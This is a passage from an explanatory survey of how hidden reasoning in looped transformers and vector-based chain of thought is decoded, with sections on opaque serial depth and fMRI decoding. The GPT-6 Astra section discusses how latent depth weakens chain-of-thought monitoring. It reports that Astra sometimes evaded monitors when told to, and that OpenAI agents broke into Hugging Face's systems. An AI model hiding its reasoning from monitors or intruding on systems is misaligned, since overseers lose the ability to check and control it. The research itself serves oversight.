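|---|---|---|
| After the block's first layer | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| After the block's fourth layer | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

At the fourth layer of every pass, the numbers seem to vanish when decoded with the logit lens alone but seem to appear when decoded with the coda lens alone. The coda is the natural choice for decoding that state because it normally receives the fourth layer's output. But it also contains two full transformer layers and, like a powerful probe, may compute part of what it seems to decode.

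Lu and colleagues then looked for a latent chain of thought. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in steps should rank 6 among its top words before 7. They used the 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, and applied each lens only at the layer where it worked best. Both results rose quickly in the rankings during the early passes, with the final answer ahead. Around the sixth pass, the order reversed for most questions, and the researchers could not explain why.

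Huginn's behaviour also gave little sign of hidden steps. Without written working, it solved 3.11% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems with four passes, 4.93% with 32, and no more with 256. With written working, it solved at least 24.87%. The model's limited ability weakens the negative result, since it solved only 19% of the simple sums.

### Cycles of fixed points

Huginn's readings jump from layer to layer in a regular pattern, and Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, offer a likely explanation. If a whole block reaches a fixed point, then each layer inside the block has a fixed point of its own. Suppose the block consists of layers $B_1$ and $B_2$, and $B_2(B_1(X)) = X$. The state between the layers is $Y = B_1(X)$. One pass later it is

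$$B_1(B_2(Y)) = B_1(B_2(B_1(X))) = B_1(X) = Y$$

$X$ and $Y$ can be very different vectors. The state then follows the same closed path on every pass, and a lens that works at one point on the path may produce nonsense at another.

Blayney and colleagues ran four models on 256 GSM8K problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its value at the 128th pass. The distance shrank rapidly in Huginn, Parcae-770M and a Llama model converted into a loop, but the states of Ouro-1.4B kept drifting. Ouro was trained with only four passes, so its behaviour after 128 is weak evidence of how it behaves in normal use. Each of its layers kept a similar attention pattern over the first eight passes.

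Experiments on untrained 12-layer models suggest that the architecture explains much of the difference. Supplying the prompt at every pass made the state converge under most arrangements of the rescaling steps, and no arrangement converged without it. Ouro's arrangement was unstable even with the prompt. In Parcae and the converted models, the linear part of the update corresponds to the factor 0.5 in the one-number example, and its largest eigenvalue has to stay below 1. In three converted models, that eigenvalue was between 0.45 and 0.52.

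Because of this cycle, researchers should compare the same layer across different passes rather than neighbouring layers, which may be doing different jobs. Blayney and colleagues found that each pass tends to repeat the whole sequence of stages that an ordinary transformer goes through once, from mixing information between words to refining the prediction. Huginn also repeated a sequence of stages, but it didn't match that of any ordinary model that the researchers knew of.

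### "Italy" in Ouro and "Tokyo" in Huginn

A lens can also fail because it is fitted to the wrong target. The Jacobian lens translates a vector by its average effect on a later vector, which in a looped model can be the final output or the state at the end of any pass. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) first fitted the lens to the final output. In Ouro-2.6B, this lens showed only punctuation throughout the first three passes. When they fitted a separate lens to the end of each pass, the same states became readable.

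Their main example was the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the middle layers of the first pass, the lens showed words such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In the second pass it showed "Italy", which is not in the prompt, and "Italy" remained readable in the third and fourth passes.

Wang and Reid then tried to carry "Italy" from the middle of the second pass to the middle of the third with the average linear map between them. They could read the concept at both points using each point's own lens, but the mapped version was only about a tenth as strong as the one in the actual third-pass state. Distance alone does not explain this, because such a map carried "Italy" across 39 layers in Qwen3.6-27B, a standard transformer.

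Their explanation is that Ouro's training forces the state at the end of each pass into a form close to output words, and the next pass converts it back into an internal form, a conversion that an average linear map can't reproduce. The end-of-pass states are unusually close to words. After the third pass, the output layer's top word matched the final one for 92% of tokens.

The lens result alone does not show whether the next pass translates "Italy" or works it out again from the prompt. Edits provide better evidence. In 192 trials, Wang and Reid replaced an intermediate concept inside the model and checked whether the answer changed to match.

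| Passes edited in Ouro-2.6B | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |

The same edit succeeded 42% of the time in the standard Qwen model. When an edit to the second pass alone failed, the new answer typically ranked seventh at the end of that pass and 44th by the end of the fourth. The original answer returned to first place, evidently because later passes restored it. Edits to the fourth pass failed because the original answer was already firmly established.

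Ouro can restore only some of the information removed from its state. Removing a single concept's direction in the second pass changed none of 42 correct answers, but removing the ten lens directions that best described the state left only six correct. Removing ten random lens directions had little effect.

Huginn behaved differently. For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", the answer "Tokyo" was readable from the second pass onwards, but each lens revealed it only in the one or two passes before the lens's target. The lens aimed at the fourth pass showed "Tokyo" in passes 2 and 3, the one aimed at the eighth in pass 7, and the one aimed at the twelfth in passes 10 and 11. Lenses for different passes were nearly identical when the researchers compared them at the same distance from their targets, as expected since every pass uses the same weights.

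Huginn keeps recomputing "Tokyo" from the prompt over the 14 passes, and its state alone preserves the content for only about two passes. Wang and Reid tested this by no longer supplying the prompt after the seventh pass. On their test prompts, the hidden answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. When they instead replaced the prompt's vectors with those of another prompt partway through, the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when they made the switch at the twelfth pass.

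The effects of edits have the same short reach. When the models were asked to name a member of a category, an edit put a different choice among Huginn's top five words 98% of the time, compared with 80% for Ouro. On the harder test with an intermediate concept, only 13% of Huginn's answers changed as intended, but it answered just 44% of these questions correctly without any edit. Editing only the layers covered by the last lens worked exactly as well as editing those covered by the last three.

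### When eight models settle on a word

These results come from one Ouro model and one Huginn model. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* applies the same measurements to the six models in the first table and to two "Thinking" versions of Ouro, which were trained further on reasoning. The study uses each model's own output path after every pass instead of fitting a lens. A word counts as settled from the pass after which the top-ranked prediction no longer changes.

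| Model | Words settled after the first pass | Predicting the next word of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 76–89% | best at pass 3 or 4, then worse |
| Ouro-Thinking | 76–89% | mostly best at pass 1 or 2, then worse |
| LoopUS | 33%, and 96% after the second | one large improvement, then flat |
| Parcae, Rec-OLMo | 76–89% | improves by 2–4 points, then flat |
| Huginn | 33%, and 90% after 8 to 11 passes | improves from 45.4% to 62.0% |

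Early settling doesn't mean that the reasoning is over after one pass. The models were writing out their answers, so each prediction could draw on the words already written, and many words in a written solution are easy to predict. The right-hand column also measures how well a pass predicts the text it is given, not how well it solves problems. This may be part of why the Thinking models look so poor. Their later passes made more correct predictions of the prompt wrong than wrong ones right.

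In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, between 73 and 88% of the total change in the probabilities came after a word had settled. In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) explain how the probabilities can keep changing while the word stays the same. If the scores of two words go from 5 and 3 to 9 and 7, both have changed considerably, but their order has not. The order changes only if a particular rival gains enough on the leading word to close the gap. By taking this into account in Huginn and Ouro-1.4B, they could place the point after which the answer was safe earlier by a further 22.5 to 34.4% of the total depth. The calculation needs the finished run, so it can't be used to decide when a model should stop.

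A settled word also differs from a settled state. The eight-model study counts a state as settled if its last steps are less than a quarter as long as its first. By this measure, 98 to 100% of states settled in the re-read loops, 93 to 96% in Ouro-2.6B and 10 to 19% in Ouro-1.4B. So the drift that Blayney and colleagues found does not apply equally to every Ouro model. Huginn's states nearly always settled, but its top-ranked word changed about 1.5 times per token while the loop ran.

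Wang and Reid report that harder questions take more passes. Ouro reached "Paris" after one pass on a question about the Eiffel Tower, but reached the sum of 47 + 38 only in the fourth. The eight-model study found almost no effect of difficulty across five levels of mathematics problems. Its graded problems are a stronger test of a general trend than Wang and Reid's few hand-picked prompts. But the two studies also measured different things, since a hidden intermediate concept can take several passes to form even if most of the words in a written solution settle at once.

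To test stability, the researchers added random noise to the starting state at the last position of the prompt. Ouro's answers stayed intact with noise as large as the state, and LoopUS's answers stayed intact with noise half as large. With noise four times the size of the state, every carry loop produced broken or unrelated text. With noise 50 times the size of the state, the re-read loops gave fluent answers on the right topic about as often as without noise, although the wording often changed.

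This comparison favours the loops that re-read their prompt vectors, because their training already starts from random states and the noise was never added to those vectors. When Wang and Reid reduced Huginn's prompt vectors to a quarter of their strength, the predicted next word changed for all eight prompts, even if the reduction applied only to the last four of 16 passes.

### Checking the readings against known steps

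With ordinary text, we don't know which intermediate steps a model should take, so a failed search like Lu and colleagues' is hard to interpret. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which every step is known. The prompt lists the links of a closed 16-node loop in shuffled order, and the model has to name the node a given number of steps from a starting node. Training covered only the written text, so it never rewarded the model for naming the nodes in between.

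Linear probes on a model that ran a four-layer block eight times found the intermediate nodes one after another, about one per pass. In a model that ran an eight-layer block four times, several nodes appeared within a single pass. In a standard 32-layer transformer that had learned the task, the probes found no intermediate nodes in the first 25 layers, then nearly all of them within five layers.

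To test whether the looped model uses these nodes, Sesodia and colleagues copied in the state from a run with a different starting node and let the remaining passes finish. When they did this after the second pass, two of three trained models always gave the copied run's answer. The third did so from the sixth pass. The sequence is therefore part of the computation. But the logit lens followed the full sequence in only one trained model for each number of passes, although linear probes worked in most. The researchers suggest that Lu and colleagues may have found so little partly because they used no trained probes. Huginn was also trained differently, with a varying number of passes and no clear sequence of steps to learn.

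Two studies of another small design sharpen the contrast. Its models memorise facts about how entities are related, then follow chains that can reach ten or more relations. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a 30-million-parameter copy and decoded its hidden states using its own output vocabulary. The final answer jumped to first place in a single pass, and this jump came later for longer chains. The intermediate entities never became readable.

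Massoli and colleagues used linear probes on a released model from the same published recipe and found the intermediate entities in the right order. They then replaced only the part of the state along the probes' directions with the corresponding part from another chain. When they did this at passes 2 to 5, the model gave the other chain's answer 79 to 97% of the time, at least 67 percentage points more often than with random directions. If the other chain had reached the same entity by a different route, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases. The two studies used different trained copies of the model, but their results most likely disagree because the vocabulary readout misses steps that the model uses.

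It is also easy to make the opposite error and see a pattern that isn't in the computation. Lam-Muir first concluded that the state slows down when the answer appears, but withdrew this claim after measuring changes in direction and length separately. About 96% of the later squared movement only changed the state's length, which doesn't affect the output layer's result. Wang and Reid at first seemed to see concepts accumulate over Huginn's passes. The rise disappeared when they fitted a lens for every pass, because the original lenses had been at unequal distances from the states they read.

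One pass also doesn't always correspond to one step. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that the same trained model advanced mainly one node per pass on some paths and mainly two on others. They then kept the block's weights fixed and trained linear maps to adjust the state before one extra pass. One map made the block advance a single node in 99.6% of tests, and another made it advance two in 98.2%. The maps treated each token separately, so they couldn't look up the next node themselves.

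The adjusted state worked largely by changing the block's attention patterns. Wu and colleagues showed this most clearly in a lightly retrained Ouro-2.6B that had to follow an object through eight handovers in four passes. The model answered none of 256 questions correctly without the adjustment and 251 with it. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 selected heads from the adjusted run into the unadjusted one gave 248 correct answers.

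A probe on a looped model may also succeed by detecting something simpler than researchers suppose. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct before the model gave it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.758 and the model's confidence in its words scored 0.515. But on a second set of 1,164 questions with longer proofs, that confidence and simple facts about each question together predicted correctness as well as the hidden states did. The probe may have mostly detected how hard the question was.

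## Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A looped transformer computes each word in its hidden states, but it still writes its longer reasoning as text. Coconut (2024) and CODI (2025) replace that text with vectors by having the model feed back its last hidden vector instead of a word. People can follow this latent reasoning only by decoding the vectors.

### How a vector takes the place of a word

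Let $F$ be the transformer and $h_t$ its final-layer vector at the latest position. Written and latent reasoning then have the same form:

$$h_t = F(\text{question},\ e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

With a written chain of thought, $g$ picks a word and looks up its vector. In Coconut, $g$ returns $h_t$ unchanged, and in CODI it is a small trained two-layer network. One special marker starts the latent phase, another ends it after a fixed number of steps, and the model then writes its answer normally. Each vector has its own position in the sequence, so later steps can attend to all the earlier ones.

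A word from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information. The last hidden vector of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 768 numbers, so even at 16 bits per number it could carry over 12,000 bits. A trained model may not use all of this capacity.

Nobody knows the right vectors for a training example, so both methods start from written solutions. Suppose a problem has three written steps. Coconut first trains the model to write all three. It then replaces the first step with one or two vectors and trains the model to write the rest. It does the same for the second and third steps, until only vectors remain between the question and the answer. Error signals from the remaining text flow back through the vectors, so training makes them useful for what comes next but doesn't require them to resemble words.

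CODI trains written and latent reasoning side by side and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{written}} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$$

The first two terms are the prediction errors of the two versions. The third measures the distance between their hidden states at one key token, and so pulls the latent version towards the state that written steps would have produced. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ set how much each term counts.

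### Vectors that the model does not need

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) used both methods to train GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Every model used six vectors. They tested the models on school mathematics (GSM8k-Aug) and on two sets of logic puzzles with invented words, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. A ProsQA puzzle might state, among many irrelevant facts, that Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, and then ask what Tom is.

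With GPT-2 Small, Coconut solved 98.0% of the ProsQA puzzles, compared with 74.2% for written reasoning and 76.0% for a model trained to answer immediately. Earlier work had attributed such results to a parallel search, in which one vector represents several branches of the puzzle at once, whereas a written word can represent only one.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this by ending the latent phase early, after zero to five vectors, and comparing the model's answer with the one it gave after all six. The table shows how much of its reasoning each model needed, on average, before its answer stopped changing.

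| Base model and dataset | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, mathematics | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-2 Small, ProsQA | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-2 Small, PrOntoQA | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama, mathematics | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama, ProsQA | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama, PrOntoQA | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave their final answer without any vectors. Replacing each vector with its average over many questions changed accuracy on the puzzles by at most 0.2 points, but lowered accuracy on mathematics by 5.8 to 31.5 points.

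The high puzzle scores seem to come from the training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained additional models that could answer immediately, after written steps or after vectors. On ProsQA, the GPT-2 version of Coconut scored 94.2% both with vectors and when it answered immediately. PrOntoQA also has a shortcut, because a model can solve every puzzle in it by repeatedly moving to the category that leads to the most further categories. These results don't rule out parallel search in other models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a study which found that models trained from scratch on latent reasoning search ProsQA in parallel, while fine-tuned ones don't.

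The three-way models also weaken the case for reasoning in vectors on mathematics problems. Latent reasoning clearly beat immediate answers in only one of four models, by 33.7% to 27.8%, and written reasoning beat both in all four. So a model can come to depend on its vectors without gaining much from them.

### Decoding a word problem

Since the vectors affected only the mathematics answers, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for readable steps in the vectors for those problems. They applied the logit lens to each vector, kept the ten top-ranked words and searched backwards for a known solution. For a problem with the steps 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, the search starts with 70 at the answer, then moves to 30 and 40 at earlier positions, and then to the numbers that produce them.

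Among correctly answered problems, the search found a complete valid solution 93% of the time for Coconut on GPT-2 Small and 65 to 71% of the time for the other three models. For these figures, the search could take starting numbers from the question. When the vectors had to contain those numbers too, the rates fell to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 Small and 8 to 17% for the others, which evidently store results but seldom the numbers used to compute them. Longer solutions were harder to find, and the rate for Coconut on GPT-2 Small fell from 99% for two steps to 38% for five.

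For comparison, the researchers searched for solutions to five other problems of the same length, and found at least one of them only 2 to 8% of the time. This baseline is easy to beat because the search begins by looking for the solution's final answer, so a solution to another problem usually fails at this first step, whatever the vectors contain. For incorrectly answered problems, the search found a valid solution 24 to 36% of the time, but it could not have succeeded in about half of these problems because the right answer was missing from the top ten words.

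A second method decodes a solution that isn't known in advance. It assumes that the top-ranked whole number in a vector is the result of a step and lists the formulas that could have produced it. It then changes numbers in the question and checks which formula predicts the new result.

One problem says that Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. It asks how many medals have been given out in all, which is ten times what the two have together. In the Llama version of CODI, the top whole number in the third vector was 17, which could come from either 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10.

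| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits all three changes. In the same way, the method matched the fifth vector to 22 + 17 = 39 and the answer to 39 × 10 = 390. The decoded numbers also help explain a mistake. When Izzy had 6 fewer medals, the fifth vector's top number was 40 instead of 38, and the model answered 400 instead of 380. But 39 was already the top whole number in the second vector, before 17 appeared, which doesn't fit a calculation in this order.

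On 460 suitable problems, the method verified a full solution for 67% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 Small when each step had to pass all three tests. The rate rose to 84% when two passes were enough and 93% when one was enough. Requiring only one pass is too weak a standard, because the wrong formula in the table also passes one test. Solutions to incorrectly answered problems were up to 62 percentage points less likely to pass, so failing to decode the steps may be a sign that the answer is wrong.

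Changing the question tests whether a vector follows the question's numbers, but not whether the answer depends on that vector. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim this dependence, but they cite an experiment in which Cywiński and colleagues (2025) copied activity between runs of CODI and found that its answers depended on the intermediate results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also warn that the vectors may be readable only because both methods learn from written solutions. A model that learned latent reasoning during its original training might be much harder to decode.

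### Similar patterns without the feedback

If the decoded steps come from feeding vectors back, they should disappear in a model that doesn't feed them back. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, built from GPT-2 Small. It was trained in the same stages as Coconut, but with the fed-back vectors replaced by learned filler inputs that are the same for every question. The model can still compute at those positions, because they attend to the question, but it can't pass a finished result back to its first layer.

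On ProsQA, the filler model's probabilities shifted towards the correct branch from one vector to the next, as Coconut's did. Earlier researchers had taken this shift as a sign of search. On mathematics, the logit lens recovered correct intermediate results more often overall from the filler model than from CODI. In every model, the order of the vectors matched the order of the written steps much less closely for later steps. A decoded intermediate result is therefore not enough to show that the model reached its answer by feeding one result into the next.

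Aswal and colleagues also removed the vectors or filler inputs when testing the models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Mixed Coconut" is a version whose training sometimes jumped between stages.

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, vectors removed | Mathematics | Mathematics, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
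| Mixed Coconut | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Filler inputs | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut's drop to 7.7% without its vectors overstates how much they contribute, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 Small got 16.8% right when they trained it to answer immediately. Part of the drop probably comes from putting the model in an unfamiliar situation. Mixed Coconut did better without its vectors, perhaps because it could still write out the steps instead after its training.

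To measure influence more directly, the researchers ran a model on one question and copied its activity at chosen positions into a run on another. If $D$ is the average divergence from the first run's predictions, the share of those predictions that the copying restores is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{after copying}}}{D_{\text{before copying}}}$$

On ProsQA, copying the vectors restored nothing. On mathematics, copying all of them together restored more than copying the question's positions did, in both versions of Coconut and in CODI. So the vectors affect answers in mathematics, even in the mixed model, which is more accurate without them. Copying a single vector had only a small effect, so this experiment can't link an answer to a particular decoded number.

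### How written words limit hidden reasoning

These are small models solving short problems. Safety researchers worry more about long stretches of reasoning that never appear as text, which the architecture of a standard transformer limits. During one pass, information moves up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones, but never from a late layer back to an early one. It can return to the first layer only as a word the model has written.

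Suppose a calculation needs 1,000 layer applications, each depending on the one before. A model with 100 layers needs at least ten passes and writes a word between passes, so intermediate results have to go into the text. A model that fits 200 layer applications into a pass needs only five passes, so it can write less.

Serial depth is the number of layer applications that follow one another before a readable word appears, counting every pass through a loop.

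| Model | Calculation | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 12 |
| Huginn, 16 passes | 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 | 68 |
| Ouro-2.6B, 4 passes | 48 × 4 | 192 |
| Coconut on GPT-2 Small, 6 vectors | 12 × 6 | about 72 |

Ouro's design fixes how many layer applications it can run without producing a word. Coconut's number grows by 12 with each added vector, so a thousand vectors would allow 12,000.

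The limit applies only to calculations with many dependent steps. The medals problem has only three, and the Llama model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer immediately solved 30.1% of problems of this kind. Even when a model has to write something down, the text may be unclear or give a misleading account of why the model chose its answer.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

Counting layers is only a rough measure, because researchers disagree about what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts simple operations instead. Each operation takes at most two numbers, and operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, one to add the numbers in pairs and one to add the two sums, and adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds.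 Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path of such operations between two points that people can read.

In a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, the first layer multiplies and applies a threshold, which takes two rounds. The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies a threshold, which takes four rounds. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes three rounds, so the network's depth is nine. The same method gives a depth of at most 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and at most 11,662 for the largest. The actual depths could be lower if there is a shallower way to compute the same function.

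Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the length of the vectors adds 400 and doubling the text adds 100, but looping through all the layers twice brings the total to 17,200. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly, so looping can add as much at once as years of ordinary scaling.

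The type of recurrence also matters. A tanh network has to process 1,024 tokens one after another, because each update bends the old state before the next begins. Mamba's update is linear, and two linear updates combine into one:

$$A_2(A_1 s + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1)\,s + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

Neighbouring updates can therefore be combined in pairs, then in groups of four, and so on. This takes about ten rounds for 1,024 tokens. The table compares each design to a single pass of an otherwise similar transformer.

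| Design | Opaque depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | one pass |
| Mamba or DeltaNet | moderately more than one pass |
| Transformer that loops all its layers $k$ times | $k$ passes |
| Coconut with $n$ vectors | $n$ passes |
| Looped transformer that shares its attention cache between passes | grows with the number of tokens |
| Model that keeps unreadable memories between tasks | no limit from the architecture alone |

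All these figures depend on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates the depth of a Google model that drafts many words at once and revises them over several rounds. Its depth is 1.1 times that of the matching ordinary model if people can read what passes between rounds, and 28.6 times if they can't.

Sheffield and colleagues settle such cases by looking at how developers built and trained the model. They count an output as readable if the model first learned to produce it from material people understand, its vocabulary has not grown beyond that material, and nobody has changed the model to treat its words as a code for something else. Coconut's vectors fail this test however well a lens decodes them. The rule lets a developer calculate opaque depth before training begins, but it also counts garbled written reasoning as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues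 suggest instead testing whether people can use the output to answer questions about the model's reasoning. By that standard, better decoding could lower a model's opaque depth without changing the model.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Serial depth became a public issue on September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved the model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), the report relied on an anonymous source familiar with Astra's development, who identified the technique as recurrent depth, or looping.

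Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* notes that he called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that Astra loops. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. The depth limit therefore comes from OpenAI itself, but the claim that Astra loops comes from press reports. It is unknown how many layers loop, how many times they run, or whether the passes share an attention cache.

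The blog Astral Codex Ten presents an argument that Pachocki's figure is reassuring. On this view, only total depth matters, whether it comes from loops or extra layers, and developers have added layers for years without protest.

Pachocki's comparison is still consistent with a large increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were no deeper than GPT-4 and perhaps somewhat shallower. If one of them had two-thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth, Astra is three times as deep as that earlier model. Astra could also be no deeper than GPT-4, since OpenAI has published neither figure.

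Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He had just led an investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, and he said that losing the agents' written reasoning would have greatly undermined the investigation. Greenblatt also helped develop Sheffield and colleagues' measure.

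Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said looping would cross one of the industry's few red lines. Other experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent for other companies. Pachocki's factor of two doesn't remove this concern, because a developer who already loops a model can add passes much more easily than other developers can add layers.

### Why Astra is harder to monitor

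OpenAI has confirmed that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring. In the tests for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model acts as a monitor, reading the reasoning and answering a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint influenced Astra's answer. The score combines how often the monitor detects the behavior when it occurred with how often it correctly reports that it didn't, so a monitor that always reports the behavior scores poorly.

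Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of written reasoning. This was mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When the two models' reasoning was equally long, several differences largely disappeared, but a gap remained on two tests. In those tests, the researchers' change to the task shifted Astra's answers, while its written reasoning justified them on grounds that appeared unrelated to the change. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better than with GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests.

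OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models without any written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can do this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra was also better at following instructions about the form of its written reasoning. When that reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it to evade a monitor. Astra sometimes avoided detection when told to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could use unrelated text to hide reasoning it needed for a task.

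Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that monitorability fell because the models had become more intelligent, not because of changes to the architecture. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, but it doesn't make the same claim about the overall fall in monitorability.

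Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and the public evidence consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. The two explanations could both be true. OpenAI found that control increased along with what Astra can do without writing, and extra depth is one way to increase that ability. To separate the causes, researchers would have to compare Astra with a model trained the same way but without the added depth.

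If written reasoning keeps getting less informative, monitors will need other evidence. OpenAI says it is investigating methods for reading a model's internal activity. It also says it will not let written reasoning become less informative beyond some limit, but it has not specified that limit. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that methods for reading internal activity can fully replace readable text, and expect the methods to become less effective as models grow.

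## Decoding mental content from brain imaging

Neuroscientists began decoding recorded brain activity about fifteen years before Hupkes and colleagues trained diagnostic classifiers on hidden states. The neuroscientists use similar statistical tools, but because they can't copy out the state of a brain, they have to decode an indirect and incomplete measurement of it.

### What a scanner measures

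Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, measures the oxygen in blood. When neurons in a region become more active, nearby blood vessels widen and bring in more oxygen than the neurons use. Blood that carries oxygen has different magnetic properties from blood that has given it up, and the scanner detects the difference.

Functional MRI takes a separate measurement in each voxel, a small block of tissue. *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) used voxels two millimetres wide, or eight cubic millimetres in volume. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons in roughly half a litre of grey matter, or about 30,000 per cubic millimetre, so each of these voxels pools the activity of about a quarter of a million neurons.

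The signal is also slow. A brief burst of neural activity causes an oxygen response that rises and falls over about ten seconds. If $n(t)$ is the neural activity in a voxel at second $t$ and $g(k)$ is the size of the response $k$ seconds after a burst, the scanner records approximately

$$y(t) = \sum_{k} g(k)\,n(t-k) + \text{noise}$$

An English speaker says about 2.5 words per second, so about 25 words fall within one 10-second brain response. With one image every two seconds, each image mixes the responses to five new words with the fading responses to the previous 20. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* that this mixing rules out precise decoding of single words.

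Magnetoencephalography (MEG) is much faster. Sensors around the head track the cortex's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond, but the fields are weak and the sensors mix signals from different sources. Electroencephalography (EEG) is as fast as MEG but has a noisier signal. Electrodes implanted in the brain avoid most of these problems but require surgery. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an implant that produced 90 characters per minute with an error rate below 6%.

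### Classification, identification and reconstruction

A decoder may classify content into categories it was trained on, identify the right item in a list of candidates, or reconstruct the content without a list. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) also distinguish transcribing the exact words from reconstructing their meaning. They warn that all these tasks can produce text but need different tests.

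*Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby et al., 2001) used brain scans to classify what people were seeing. Six people looked at pictures from eight categories, including faces, cats, houses and shoes. The researchers split each person's scans in half and correlated the voxel patterns from the two halves. They counted a classification as correct if, for example, the shoe pattern from one half matched the shoe pattern from the other half better than it matched the house pattern. The method was correct in 96% of these comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Leaving out the voxels that responded most strongly to either category hardly lowered the score, so the information was spread over a wide area.

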